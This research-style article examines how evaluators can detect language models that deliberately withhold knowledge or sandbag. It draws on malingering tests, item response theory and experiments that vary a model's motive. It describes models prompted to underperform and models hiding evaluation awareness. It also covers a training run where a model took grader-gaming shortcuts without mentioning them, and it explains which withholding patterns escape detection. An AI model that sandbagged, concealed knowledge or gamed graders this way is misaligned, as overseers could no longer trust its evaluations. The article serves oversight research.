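*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time, more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't add up the coins would be right about half the time, and the chance of being wrong ten times in a row would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. The suspect therefore almost certainly knew the right answers.

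Psychologists call this method symptom validity testing. Every item has to be a forced choice, so that a respondent who doesn't know the answer must guess. With n items and m equally tempting options, a guesser gets exactly x right with probability

P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] × (1/m)^x × (1 − 1/m)^(n − x)

The evaluator adds up these probabilities for the observed score and every lower one. Suppose someone gets 38 right out of 100 two-option items, when guessing would give 50 on average. The probabilities for scores from 0 to 38 add up to 0.0105, so a guesser would do this badly about one time in 95. The highest score significantly below chance at the 5% level is 41, because a guesser would score 41 or lower 4.4% of the time.

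A test for below-chance scores should add the probability of the observed score to the probabilities of all lower scores. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives limits for hearing tests with up to ten options and 100 trials, but bases them on the probability of each exact score. Under this rule, 45 out of 100 on a two-option test counts as significantly below chance, because a guesser gets exactly 45 right only 4.8% of the time. But a guesser gets 45 or fewer right 18% of the time, so the rule would wrongly flag 18% of honest guessers.

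Extra options make the test much weaker. Five wrong answers in a row are significant when there are two options, but with ten options, significance takes 29 in a row, because a guesser is wrong 90% of the time.

In practice, the options are rarely equally tempting. Frederick and Denney (1998), in *Minding Your Ps and Qs When Using Forced-Choice Recognition Tests*, found in simulations that this makes the test more conservative, as long as the chance of guessing correctly still averages about 50%. For example, if guessers are right 70% of the time on half of the items and 30% on the other half, their scores vary less than with even odds, and a score of 38 or lower becomes rarer (about 0.6%). If the wrong options are more tempting on average, honest guessers are at risk of being misclassified. With an average of 45%, about one in ten would score 38 or lower.

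A score far below chance rules out ignorance and random error, but not a false belief. A model that believed a popular misconception could get nearly every question about it wrong. A faulty answer key could have the same effect.

Many people who fake an impairment avoid scoring below chance. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering. But in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report that laboratory studies catch only 40% to 60% of people who feign, and clear about 95% of honest respondents. About 40% of feigners choose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

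Orthey and colleagues tried to detect people who deliberately mix right and wrong answers. They asked 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness on 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. The number of right answers did not distinguish the two groups in the standard version of the test (AUROC 0.53). Counting how often each person switched between right and wrong answers did somewhat better (0.69), because people who try to look random switch too often. Counting switches is unlikely to help with a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, since the model has no access to its earlier answers and so can't balance new ones against them.

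Clinicians often set the cut-off for suspected faking well above chance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, respondents see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, examiners should suspect faking at 45 or lower, although only scores of 18 or lower are significantly below chance. The higher cut-off is possible because the task looks harder than it is, and people with real impairments usually do well. To use a similar cut-off for a language model, an evaluator would need to know how models without the relevant knowledge normally score.

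### How much a model must withhold

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items, which corresponds to θ in the earlier notation, and guesses on the rest. On a share c of the items it knows, it withholds the answer by choosing a wrong option. Its expected accuracy on items with m options is

k(1 − c) + (1 − k)/m

The first term is for answers that the model knows and gives, and the second is for lucky guesses. Accuracy is below 1/m when

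k(1 − c) + 1/m − k/m < 1/m

Subtracting 1/m from both sides and dividing by k leaves 1 − c < 1/m, or

c > 1 − 1/m

With two options, a model must withhold more than half of what it knows for its expected score to fall below chance. With four options it must withhold more than 75%, and with ten more than 90%. These thresholds are the same no matter how much the model knows.

A model can therefore withhold much of what it knows and still score well above chance. If it knows 80% of the answers on a two-option test, withholds 30% of those, and guesses on the questions it can't answer, it scores 56% + 10% = 66%. It would have scored 90% if it had withheld nothing.

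The limit also assumes that the model chooses wrong options when it withholds. If it picks at random instead, each withheld item still has a 1/m chance of being right, and expected accuracy becomes

k(1 − c) + (kc + 1 − k)/m

This equals 1/m when c is 1 and is higher for any smaller c, so a model that withholds by guessing never has an expected score below chance, even if it hides everything it knows.

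Selective withholding is easy to miss in a total score. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-option questions, 100 of them on a sensitive subject. The model knows 80% of the answers in every subject and guesses the rest, but it deliberately gives the wrong answer to 80% of the sensitive questions it knows. It withholds only 8% of its knowledge overall, and its total score is 83.6%. But it gets only about 26 of the 100 sensitive questions right, and random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a million tests.

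If the model knows little about the sensitive subject, its guesses can hide the withholding. Suppose it knows 20 of the 100 answers and withholds 16 of them. It gets the other four right, plus about 40 of the 80 it guesses, for a score of about 44. Guessing on every question would produce a score of 44 or lower 14% of the time. But if a readout gives high confidence on exactly the 20 questions whose answers the model knows, the evaluator can score those separately. The model gets 4 of those 20 right, and guessing would produce a score that low only 0.6% of the time.

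Selecting questions in this way removes the guesses, but to score below chance the model must still withhold more than half of what it knows on the selected two-option questions. The evaluator must select them by the readout's confidence alone, because choosing questions where the readout is right and the model is wrong would guarantee a score of zero. The readout must also track what the model knows, not the answer that the prompt calls for.

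The evaluator could detect a smaller c by replacing chance with a stricter baseline, such as the model's accuracy on neutral questions where the readout is equally confident. Like the earlier estimate of c from neutral questions, this works only if the sensitive questions are no harder than the neutral ones.

### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether sandbagging models score below chance. The preregistered pilot used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, three small models far behind current ones. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One instruction told the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. Cacioli decided in advance that the approach would be worth pursuing if at least three of the 12 combinations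 of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance rate.

No model scored below chance when told to do badly. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions. Llama's accuracy fell in every subject. Its answers mostly moved towards the middle of the list, with E chosen 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, and it did not seem to be avoiding the right answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points after it was told to do badly.

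The derivation above helps explain the result. Depending on the subject, Llama gave wrong answers to 35% to 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With ten options, a model has to withhold more than 90% of what it knows to fall below chance, so even a model that deliberately chose wrong answers at Llama's rate would have scored above chance and gone undetected by this test.

A more specific instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct, had a very different effect. These are the accuracies on economics questions:

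| Model | Ordinary instruction | "Deliberately underperform" | Pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi could clearly avoid right answers, but the general instruction to underperform didn't make them do it. Their scores also suggest that dividing items into known and unknown is too simple. Qwen's ordinary accuracy in physics was 33.8%, which implies that it knew about 26% of the answers and guessed the rest. If it had withheld every answer it knew and guessed the rest as before, it would have scored about 7%. It scored 3%, probably because a model that can't identify the right answer may still be able to avoid it by choosing the option that seems least likely.

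The pilot left the options in their original order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from how the questions were written. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), used the same 2,000 questions but also rotated each list of options by a random number of places. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the rotated order. Across all ten letters, the two sets of frequencies correlated at 0.9994.

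The preregistered test gave a less clear result. Cacioli had expected a model that answered by position to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3%, and on 19.7% it chose the same content under its new letter. It therefore had a stable overall preference for certain letters, but the wording still affected which questions it answered with them.

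With the rotated options, Llama was also much more accurate when the correct answer was at E (72.1%) than when it was at A (4.3%). Llama chose E about half the time. If it had chosen letters without regard to the question, it would have been right about half the time when the correct answer was at E, and about 10% of the time overall. Its accuracy with the original order was 21.7%, so it was still using some of what it knew.

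A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), gave two Llama models six versions of the instruction to do badly. One version told them to work out the most likely correct answer and then avoid it. Llama-3-8B answered I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B answered I on 87.4% and scored 12.8%, even though this version seems the most likely to produce scores below chance. How easy a question was for a model under the ordinary instruction made almost no difference to whether the model got it right. A test for below-chance scores would not have distinguished either model from one that didn't know the answers.

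Cacioli suggests looking for answers that cluster on a few letters, which would have flagged Llama in the pilot immediately. However, clustering doesn't establish withholding, because both Llama models also chose option I every time when they received only instructions about the answer format and no question. It is also not known how often other stressful or confusing prompts produce the same pattern. More capable models might choose plausible wrong answers instead of repeating a few letters, in which case the clustering would disappear and scores below chance might become more common.

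### Failing the easy questions

The pattern of questions a respondent failed can be very informative, but a total score doesn't show it. Orthey and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick and Foster with puzzles of increasing difficulty. People who tried normally did well on the easy puzzles and gradually declined to chance as the puzzles got harder. People who feigned an impairment did worse than chance on the easy puzzles and moved up towards chance on the hard ones.

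Feigners may also respond to how hard a test looks. In another case that Orthey and colleagues cite, a patient had to remember a five-digit number and pick it out from two options after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old did better than chance at every interval. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after the longer waits. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) reports that, among 1,032 people undergoing forensic examinations, sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores on two of three tests.

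To use this idea on a language model, an evaluator has to know which questions are easy. Item response theory estimates this from the results of many test-takers. In the two-parameter version, a model with ability t passes item j with probability

P_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_j(t − d_j)))

Here d_j is the item's difficulty, and w_j is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If w_j is 1, a model passes 90% of the time when its ability is 2.2 units above the difficulty and 10% of the time when it is 2.2 units below.

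A person-fit statistic measures how unusual a set of results is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. The most common one, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood L, which adds ln P_j for each item passed and ln(1 − P_j) for each item failed. It then compares L with its expected value:

l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

A large negative value means the results were much less likely than usual. Suppose a test has five easy items, which a model of average ability passes 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it passes 10% of the time. Each easy item passed or hard item failed adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to L, and each easy item failed or hard item passed adds ln 0.1 = −2.30. L then has an expected value of −3.25 and a standard deviation of 2.08. The three models below have the same score and estimated ability.

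| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Total | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | −1.05 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 | −3.16 |

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. A model passed an item by giving the response the benchmark rewarded, such as refusing a harmful request. To simulate sandbagging, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. These models were hiding their usual willingness to comply, so sandbagging raised their scores instead of lowering them.

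The researchers tested models on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, instructing some to be extra cautious on every request, some only on the category of harm where they normally did worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. An auditor saw only the responses and flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower. This cut-off also flagged 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction.

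| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit | Median change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% (28 of 31 runs) | 0.24 to 0.35 for both selective versions |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% (29 of 30) | |
| On every request | 35% (11 of 31) | 1.69 |

Selective caution produces odd combinations, such as a model that refuses subtle requests in one category but complies with blatant ones in others. Uniform caution makes the model look like a stricter but otherwise ordinary model. Of the three phrasings of the instruction, the one that gave the model an incentive was an exception. Person-fit flagged 70% of its uniform runs, compared with 18% and 20% for the other two.

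To catch uniform caution, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two methods detected 94% to 97% of the runs in each version.

The second method needs an estimate from an earlier time when the model was behaving normally, and a new model may not have one. A model's ability may also change for reasons other than withholding. In the study, the scores of one model's responses changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark when it was accessed through the same online service two months later. Repeated runs would normally differ on about 2%. The provider may have changed the model or how it ran.

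The detection rates are high, but if sandbagging is rare, most flags will be false. With 10 selective sandbaggers among 1,000 models, only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Flagging a model when either method gives an unusual result can't reduce the number of false alarms and may increase it. Each detection rate is also based on about 30 runs, so the 90% figure is compatible with a true rate between 74% and 98%.

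Person-fit also depends on accurate estimates of item properties such as discrimination. When the researchers split the models into two groups, the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one group kept only 38% of it in the other. Prior assumptions that kept the estimates from becoming extreme raised this to 76%. Even 192 test-takers is a small sample by the standards of human testing.

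Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than scheming models, which could vary their behaviour more cleverly across tests. They did not test models trained to evade these methods. Their experiment also concerned excessive caution, so the method might perform differently on models that give wrong answers to hide what they know.

An unusual pattern of failures can also come from uneven knowledge. A censored Qwen model that denied well-known events but answered obscure history questions correctly would probably have a low l_z. So would a model whose developer had removed those events from its training data. A low l_z makes generally low ability an unlikely explanation for the failures, but it can't show whether the model is withholding the knowledge or never learned it.

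### Comparing a strategy with incompetence

An evaluator who can predict how a sandbagging model would behave can use a more direct test. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent whose goal is to take dangerous actions but which must first pass an evaluation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. Here the agent chooses among five actions on each of 50 tasks and earns between 0 and 90 points each time, with more points for more dangerous results. If its total reaches a safety threshold, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise, it can act freely after the evaluation.

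The best strategy is often to act dangerously for a while and then hold back as the total approaches the threshold. Dyer and colleagues compared this with an incompetent agent that always takes the least dangerous action. Their test uses the ratio

P(scores | strategic agent) / P(scores | incompetent agent)

The most dangerous action scores 90 points 75% of the time, and the least dangerous one does so 1% of the time. If the strategic agent would take the most dangerous action on a given task, a score of 90 multiplies the ratio by 75. If it would also take the least dangerous action, the two probabilities are equal and the score provides no evidence.

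This explains why the test fails under strict evaluation. With a threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the two agents almost perfectly, even if the strategic agent expected an extremely long period of freedom. A threshold of 100 allows only one 90-point result, so the strategic agent had to hold back almost from the start. The test was nearly useless at that threshold once the agent expected 100 free steps afterwards.

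A likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, but an evaluator is unlikely to know a real model's strategy that precisely. A genuinely incompetent model may not always take the weakest action, and a sophisticated agent could hold back in a way designed to defeat the test. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how long it would be free afterwards. In their simulations, an agent with less reason to hold back showed more of its ability, which made sandbagging easier to recognise.

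## Changing the reason to withhold and watching the disagreement

An evaluator can test experimentally for the effect in Dyer and colleagues' simulations by keeping the items and the readout fixed and randomizing, for each conversation, whether the prompt gives the model a reason to withhold S. Ordinary errors should be equally common with and without the reason. If the model is withholding S, then among cases where its report does not show S, the readout should show S more often when the prompt gives the reason.

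Language models suit this design well because they can receive the same item in two separate conversations with no memory carried between them, whereas a person may remember an earlier answer and try to stay consistent. The abortion survey also varied the pressure on its respondents by offering privacy, but it changed the questions at the same time.

### The expected rise

Suppose first that the model has no reason to withhold and c is zero. The readout shows S and the report does not with probability

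P(A=0, B=1) = θ(1 − a)b + (1 − θ)(1 − f_A)f_B

The first term covers cases where the report misses S by mistake, and the second covers the readout's false alarms. When the model has a reason to withhold, the report shows S in only (1 − c)a of the S-present cases, so the probability becomes

P(A=0, B=1) = θ[1 − (1 − c)a]b + (1 − θ)(1 − f_A)f_B

The false alarms cancel when we subtract one from the other, and the rise is

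θb{[1 − (1 − c)a] − (1 − a)} = θabc

The factor a appears because withholding makes no difference in cases the report would have missed anyway. With θ = 0.4, a = 0.9, b = 0.85 and c = 0.2, the rise is about 6.1 percentage points. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 conversations per row, assuming false-positive rates of 5% for the report and 10% for the readout. The last row is for a rival explanation.

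| | Both show S | Only the report | Only the readout | Neither | Readout's yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to withhold | 309 | 81 | 91 | 519 | 400 |
| Reason given, 20% withheld | 248 | 70 | 152 | 530 | 400 |
| Reason given, model changes its mind | 251 | 71 | 149 | 529 | 400 |

Estimating c takes both of the first two rows, which measure a in one condition and (1 − c)a in the other. Dividing the rise by the shared yeses in the first row gives 61/309, or about 0.197, close to the true c of 0.2.

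If the model withholds in a share c₀ of cases without the added reason and c₁ with it, disagreement rises by θab(c₁ − c₀). Cywiński and colleagues' gender model might therefore show no rise, since it learned in training to deny its knowledge regardless of the prompt. A condition that rewards disclosure might lower c₀, but a null result still wouldn't establish that the model is candid.

### What has to stay the same

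The derivation assumes that the reason to withhold changes only the report, not how often the model represents S or how well the readout works. An easy partial check is to compare the readout's yes-rate in the two conditions. That rate is θb + (1 − θ)f_B, which contains neither a nor c, so it should be the same in both.

Suppose withholding disrupts the activations so much that the readout flags only 10% of the withheld cases. The rise in disagreement then shrinks from 6.1 percentage points to 0.1. But the readout's yes-rate also falls, from 40% to 34%, so the evaluator can tell that the experiment has failed.

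A steady yes-rate is necessary but not sufficient to show withholding. In the table's last row, the prompt makes the model stop representing S in 80 of the 400 cases, and its answers match what it now represents. The readout tracks the wording of the items instead of the model's state, so it flags the same cases as before. The counts are almost the same as with withholding.

Even a readout that flipped a coin would show a rise. In the withholding example, the report loses 72 yeses. A coin would flag half of them, producing a rise of 3.6 percentage points even though its yes-rate stayed the same. The evaluator should therefore check whether the readout flags a larger share of the lost yeses than of all cases. The good readout flags 85% of the lost yeses but only 40% of all cases, whereas the coin flags 50% of both.

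### Pressure, evidence and placebos

To test whether a readout follows the model's state, the evaluator needs a condition in which that state should change. Yang and Yeung (2026) created items suited to this test in *Resist and Update*. Each item hides one of two answers and gives clues of stated reliability, so anyone can calculate the correct probability. The researchers recorded a model's answer and then changed the prompt. Some versions added real evidence, and others added only pressure from a user. Two placebo versions changed the style of the text or the user's prestige.

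| Change to the prompt | Answers reversed by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Different style | 0% |
| Different prestige | 0% |
| Pressure from the user | 77% |
| Evidence for the other answer | 98% |
| Contradiction by a witness described as an expert | 60% |
| Contradiction by a witness described as no better than chance | 54% |

The placebo results suggest that an arbitrary change to the prompt probably would not reverse the answers. But the model gave in to a worthless witness nearly as often as to an expert, so it may partly treat insistence as evidence. If it does, some of the reversals under pressure are sincere changes of mind.

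Yang and Yeung think the original belief remains recoverable. They took the internal signal for the model's answer from a run without pressure and inserted it into the pressured run, which restored the original answer essentially every time. This shows that the signal controls the answer, but because the signal came from a different run, the result doesn't show that the model still held the belief under pressure. Applying a frozen readout to the pressured run would test that more directly.

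An evaluator can test for withholding with the same kinds of change. A placebo should change neither the report nor the readout, evidence against S should lower both, and a reason to withhold should lower only the report. The readout that tracked the items' wording would fail the evidence condition, because it would still flag cases where the model had learned that S was false.

The reason can also vary in strength. With θ, a and b as before, withheld shares of 10%, 20% and 40% would raise disagreement by 3.1, 6.1 and 12.2 percentage points. It would be hard to attribute such a series to the extra text alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* strengthens the instruction to deceive rivals in steps, from a hint to a very strong order. The truth scores of probes refitted at each step shifted as the instruction grew stronger, but the frozen probe's scores did not, which is another reason to keep the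 readout frozen.

But stronger reasons won't necessarily lead to more withholding. A dramatic threat may lead the model to treat the prompt as a possible test, and some small models did not follow Cacioli's instruction to underperform.

### Role-play and shifts in the readout

Many prompts give a model a reason to withhold by assigning it a role, and Smith and colleagues warned that such a prompt may change the model's beliefs instead. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They used truth probes to score false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

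Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a persona changed what it said but had little effect on the probe scores. After fine-tuning on answers written in character, the model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time, but the probe scores for the false statements rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those statements 14% of the time.

Emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, had a much larger effect. False statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Prompting a model to play a role is therefore less likely to change its beliefs than training that alters its character.

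Some readouts do change with the role, though. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a dialogue in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The internal signal for factuality flipped back and forth as the model played each side. The paper attributes this to role-play and describes a change in the model's underlying knowledge as unlikely. If that is right, a role could disrupt the readout without changing S. Perhaps settled questions about physics are less vulnerable to this than questions about the model itself.

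Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting alone shifts a probe's absolute scores, so they compared groups of statements within each condition. They also replaced the biographical facts that induced a persona with neutral facts of the same length, and the effect did not appear. A motive experiment can include neutral items under both prompts as a control. If their scores also shift, the prompt has changed the probe's scores in general.

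Training can shift the scale much further. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that teaches models to bluff on problems whose answers they cannot derive. It uses a frozen probe fitted to the original model, where a positive score meant a problem was derivable. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, the average score of underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so the original cut-off would have classed many of them as derivable. But derivable problems scored +22 to +27 on average, and the probe still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The yes-rate check would have failed even though the models still represented the two kinds differently. When a reason to withhold comes from training, the evaluator should therefore compare rankings as well as yes-rates.

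### Acting on information left unsaid

A model that withholds S may still use it. Its behaviour then provides a second signature of withholding, one that can separate the last two rows of the first table. Suppose the model takes a certain action in 80% of cases where it represents S and 20% of cases where it doesn't. Among the cases that only the readout flags, the action should occur

- 42% of the time when the model has no reason to withhold;
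- 58% of the time when it has a reason and withholds S;
- 31% of the time when the prompt has changed its mind.

This assumes that the prompt does not affect the action directly. A model that hides S thoroughly might also stop acting on it, and the second signature would then disappear.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams built two model organisms whose behaviour can reveal that they recognise a test without saying so. They trained the models to write Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in settings that resemble tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning so that no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings than in deployment-like ones, by 7.0 percentage points in the model based on Nemotron and 65.3 in the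 smaller one based on Qwen3.5. Probes trained on other kinds of task to distinguish tests from deployment could still do so from the code, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

The coding habit shows that the information remained after the researchers removed the words. But because the model didn't remove them, the result is little evidence of whether a model would choose to leave them out. Test-like wording might also trigger the habit directly, as a reflex.

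Donnelly and colleagues' model, which marks its recognition with a section sign, allows a further check, because the researchers also varied what they told it about the setting. These are the shares of answers that contained the sign:

| What the system prompt says about the setting | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% |
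| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These prompts change the state S, so they correspond to the evidence condition, and the sign mostly follows them. The sign does not respond to "deployment", which is not very surprising because someone could test a deployed model. It is less reliable on tasks that use tools. It appeared in only 6.3% of answers on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

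The internal readouts did worse than the sign. Donnelly and colleagues report that the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks, the best activation oracle 0.63, and the best version of a tool that translates activations into likely words 0.72. The cases flagged by readouts this weak would contain only slightly more of the lost yeses than the same number of cases picked at random.

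Test recognition is also hard to study by changing the motive, because the recognition is often itself the reason to withhold. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The line both told the model it was in a test and gave it a reason to behave well, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. peralice calls the results very tentative. An evaluator could avoid this problem by giving the model a reason to withhold that reveals nothing about testing, such as a rule against commenting on the purpose of a conversation.

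### Changing the activations directly

Some researchers change a model's activations instead of its prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probe scores for test awareness hardly correlated with what six open models said about being tested (below 0.19 in every model). In four of the six, the correlation was no higher than for random directions in the activations. These low correlations are weak evidence of withholding, because all the prompts came from one benchmark and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness, which left little variation to correlate. But when the researchers added the probe's direction to a model's activations, the model spoke more about being tested, which showed a link that the correlations had missed.

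*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the behaviour. Strengthening the first direction made a model organism behave more as it would in a test, but its mentions of testing did not increase proportionally. Information about the setting can therefore affect a model's actions more than its words.

But an intervention on the report can also change the readout. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fixed the activity of 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when models mentioned a test. Stated recognition of a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, the only model in which they measured it, the probe's score for internal recognition also fell, even when the text stayed the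 same. So the drop in stated recognition may reflect weaker internal recognition, and the assumption behind θabc fails.

The same model also refused fewer harmful requests, partly because some of these neurons promote refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals returned, while the model still rarely mentioned tests. The drop in refusals resembles the second signature, but behaviour is useful evidence about a hidden state only if the intervention doesn't also change the behaviour by another route.

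### HIV treatment that people did not report

One medical survey had an unusually good readout and clear behaviour, but it did not experimentally vary people's motives. In the PopART trial in Zambia and South Africa, interviewers visited people at home and asked, "What was your last HIV test result?" Nakalega, Haines and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Biomarker-Confirmed Antiretroviral Therapy and Self-Reported HIV Status*, compared the answers with blood tests. Of 3,240 people who had HIV and whose blood contained HIV drugs, 552 (17.0%) said that they were negative or did not know their status.

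The drugs are strong evidence that these people had been diagnosed and were acting on it. Treatment had suppressed the virus in 93.1% of those who did not report their status and 93.8% of those who did, so the two groups seem to have taken their medicine about equally well. Recording mistakes alone are unlikely to produce a rate of 17%.

Several innocent explanations remain. The question was about the last test, and someone whose treatment had made the virus undetectable might sincerely call that result negative. Others may believe they are cured. In a study from Mozambique that Nakalega and colleagues cite, some people said they hadn't told health workers about an earlier diagnosis because they believed they were cured and wanted to confirm it. A few participants may also have taken the drugs to prevent infection, before they knew they had HIV.

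The rate varied from 5.3% in one community to 43.1% in another. Local stigma or differences between interviewing teams could explain this. People aged 18 to 24 were 2.3 times as likely not to report their status as those aged 40 or over, and men and people in full-time formal jobs also reported it less often. These groups may have had more to lose by reporting it, although the survey did not measure stigma.

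The trial randomly assigned communities to different programmes of testing and treatment. Non-reporting averaged 17.9% in communities with the programme and 18.7% in the others. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from a third less non-reporting to 58% more. The comparison is weak evidence about motive because nobody knows whether the programme changed people's reasons for secrecy.

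The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell deliberate concealment from misclassification by the survey. An experiment could, by letting a random half of the participants answer the same question in private. People who misunderstood the question or thought they were cured should give the same answer either way, but some of those hiding their status from the interviewer should report it in private.

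### Google's accidental penalty

A company's training process can also create a reason to withhold. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

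Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% drop was in the frequency of words related to shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the model did not mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it did not mention. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in vocabulary would come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

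Here the solution serves as the readout, because a grader can find a shortcut in it whether or not the shortcut also appears in the reasoning. The penalty gave the model a reason to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, but Google did not assign the penalty at random. The figures compare the beginning and end of a single run, and the model also changed in other ways during that run. It took more shortcuts, and with practice it may have needed less written reasoning to find them. The kinds of shortcut may also have changed.

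Google's comparison with a similar run makes practice a less likely explanation. In that run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. However, the comparison included only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how much such runs differ by chance. The differences can be large, as they were between Llama's runs in the ally and rival game.

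We also cannot tell from the solutions whether the model recognised the shortcuts it didn't mention as shortcuts, and it was withholding only if it did. A stronger experiment would start several copies of a model from the same point, apply the penalty to a random half of them, and use a frozen readout to check whether both halves still recognised their shortcuts. This experiment could also detect withholding that training has made habitual, which changing the prompt may not affect.

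## Sample sizes and the analyses evaluations should report

A motive experiment can miss withholding simply because it is too small. Suppose S is present in 40% of cases. Without a reason to withhold, the report shows S in 90% of those cases, and the readout shows it in 85%. If their false-positive rates are 2% and 5%, the chance that only the readout shows S in a given conversation is

p₀ = 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.063

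If a reason leads the model to withhold S in 20% of the cases where it is present, this chance rises by θabc, or 0.061, to p₁ = 0.125. The number of conversations needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. The result is about 355 conversations per condition. If the model withholds in only 2% of cases, the rise shrinks to 0.6 percentage points and the experiment needs about 26,000 conversations per condition, because the formula for n divides by the square of the rise.

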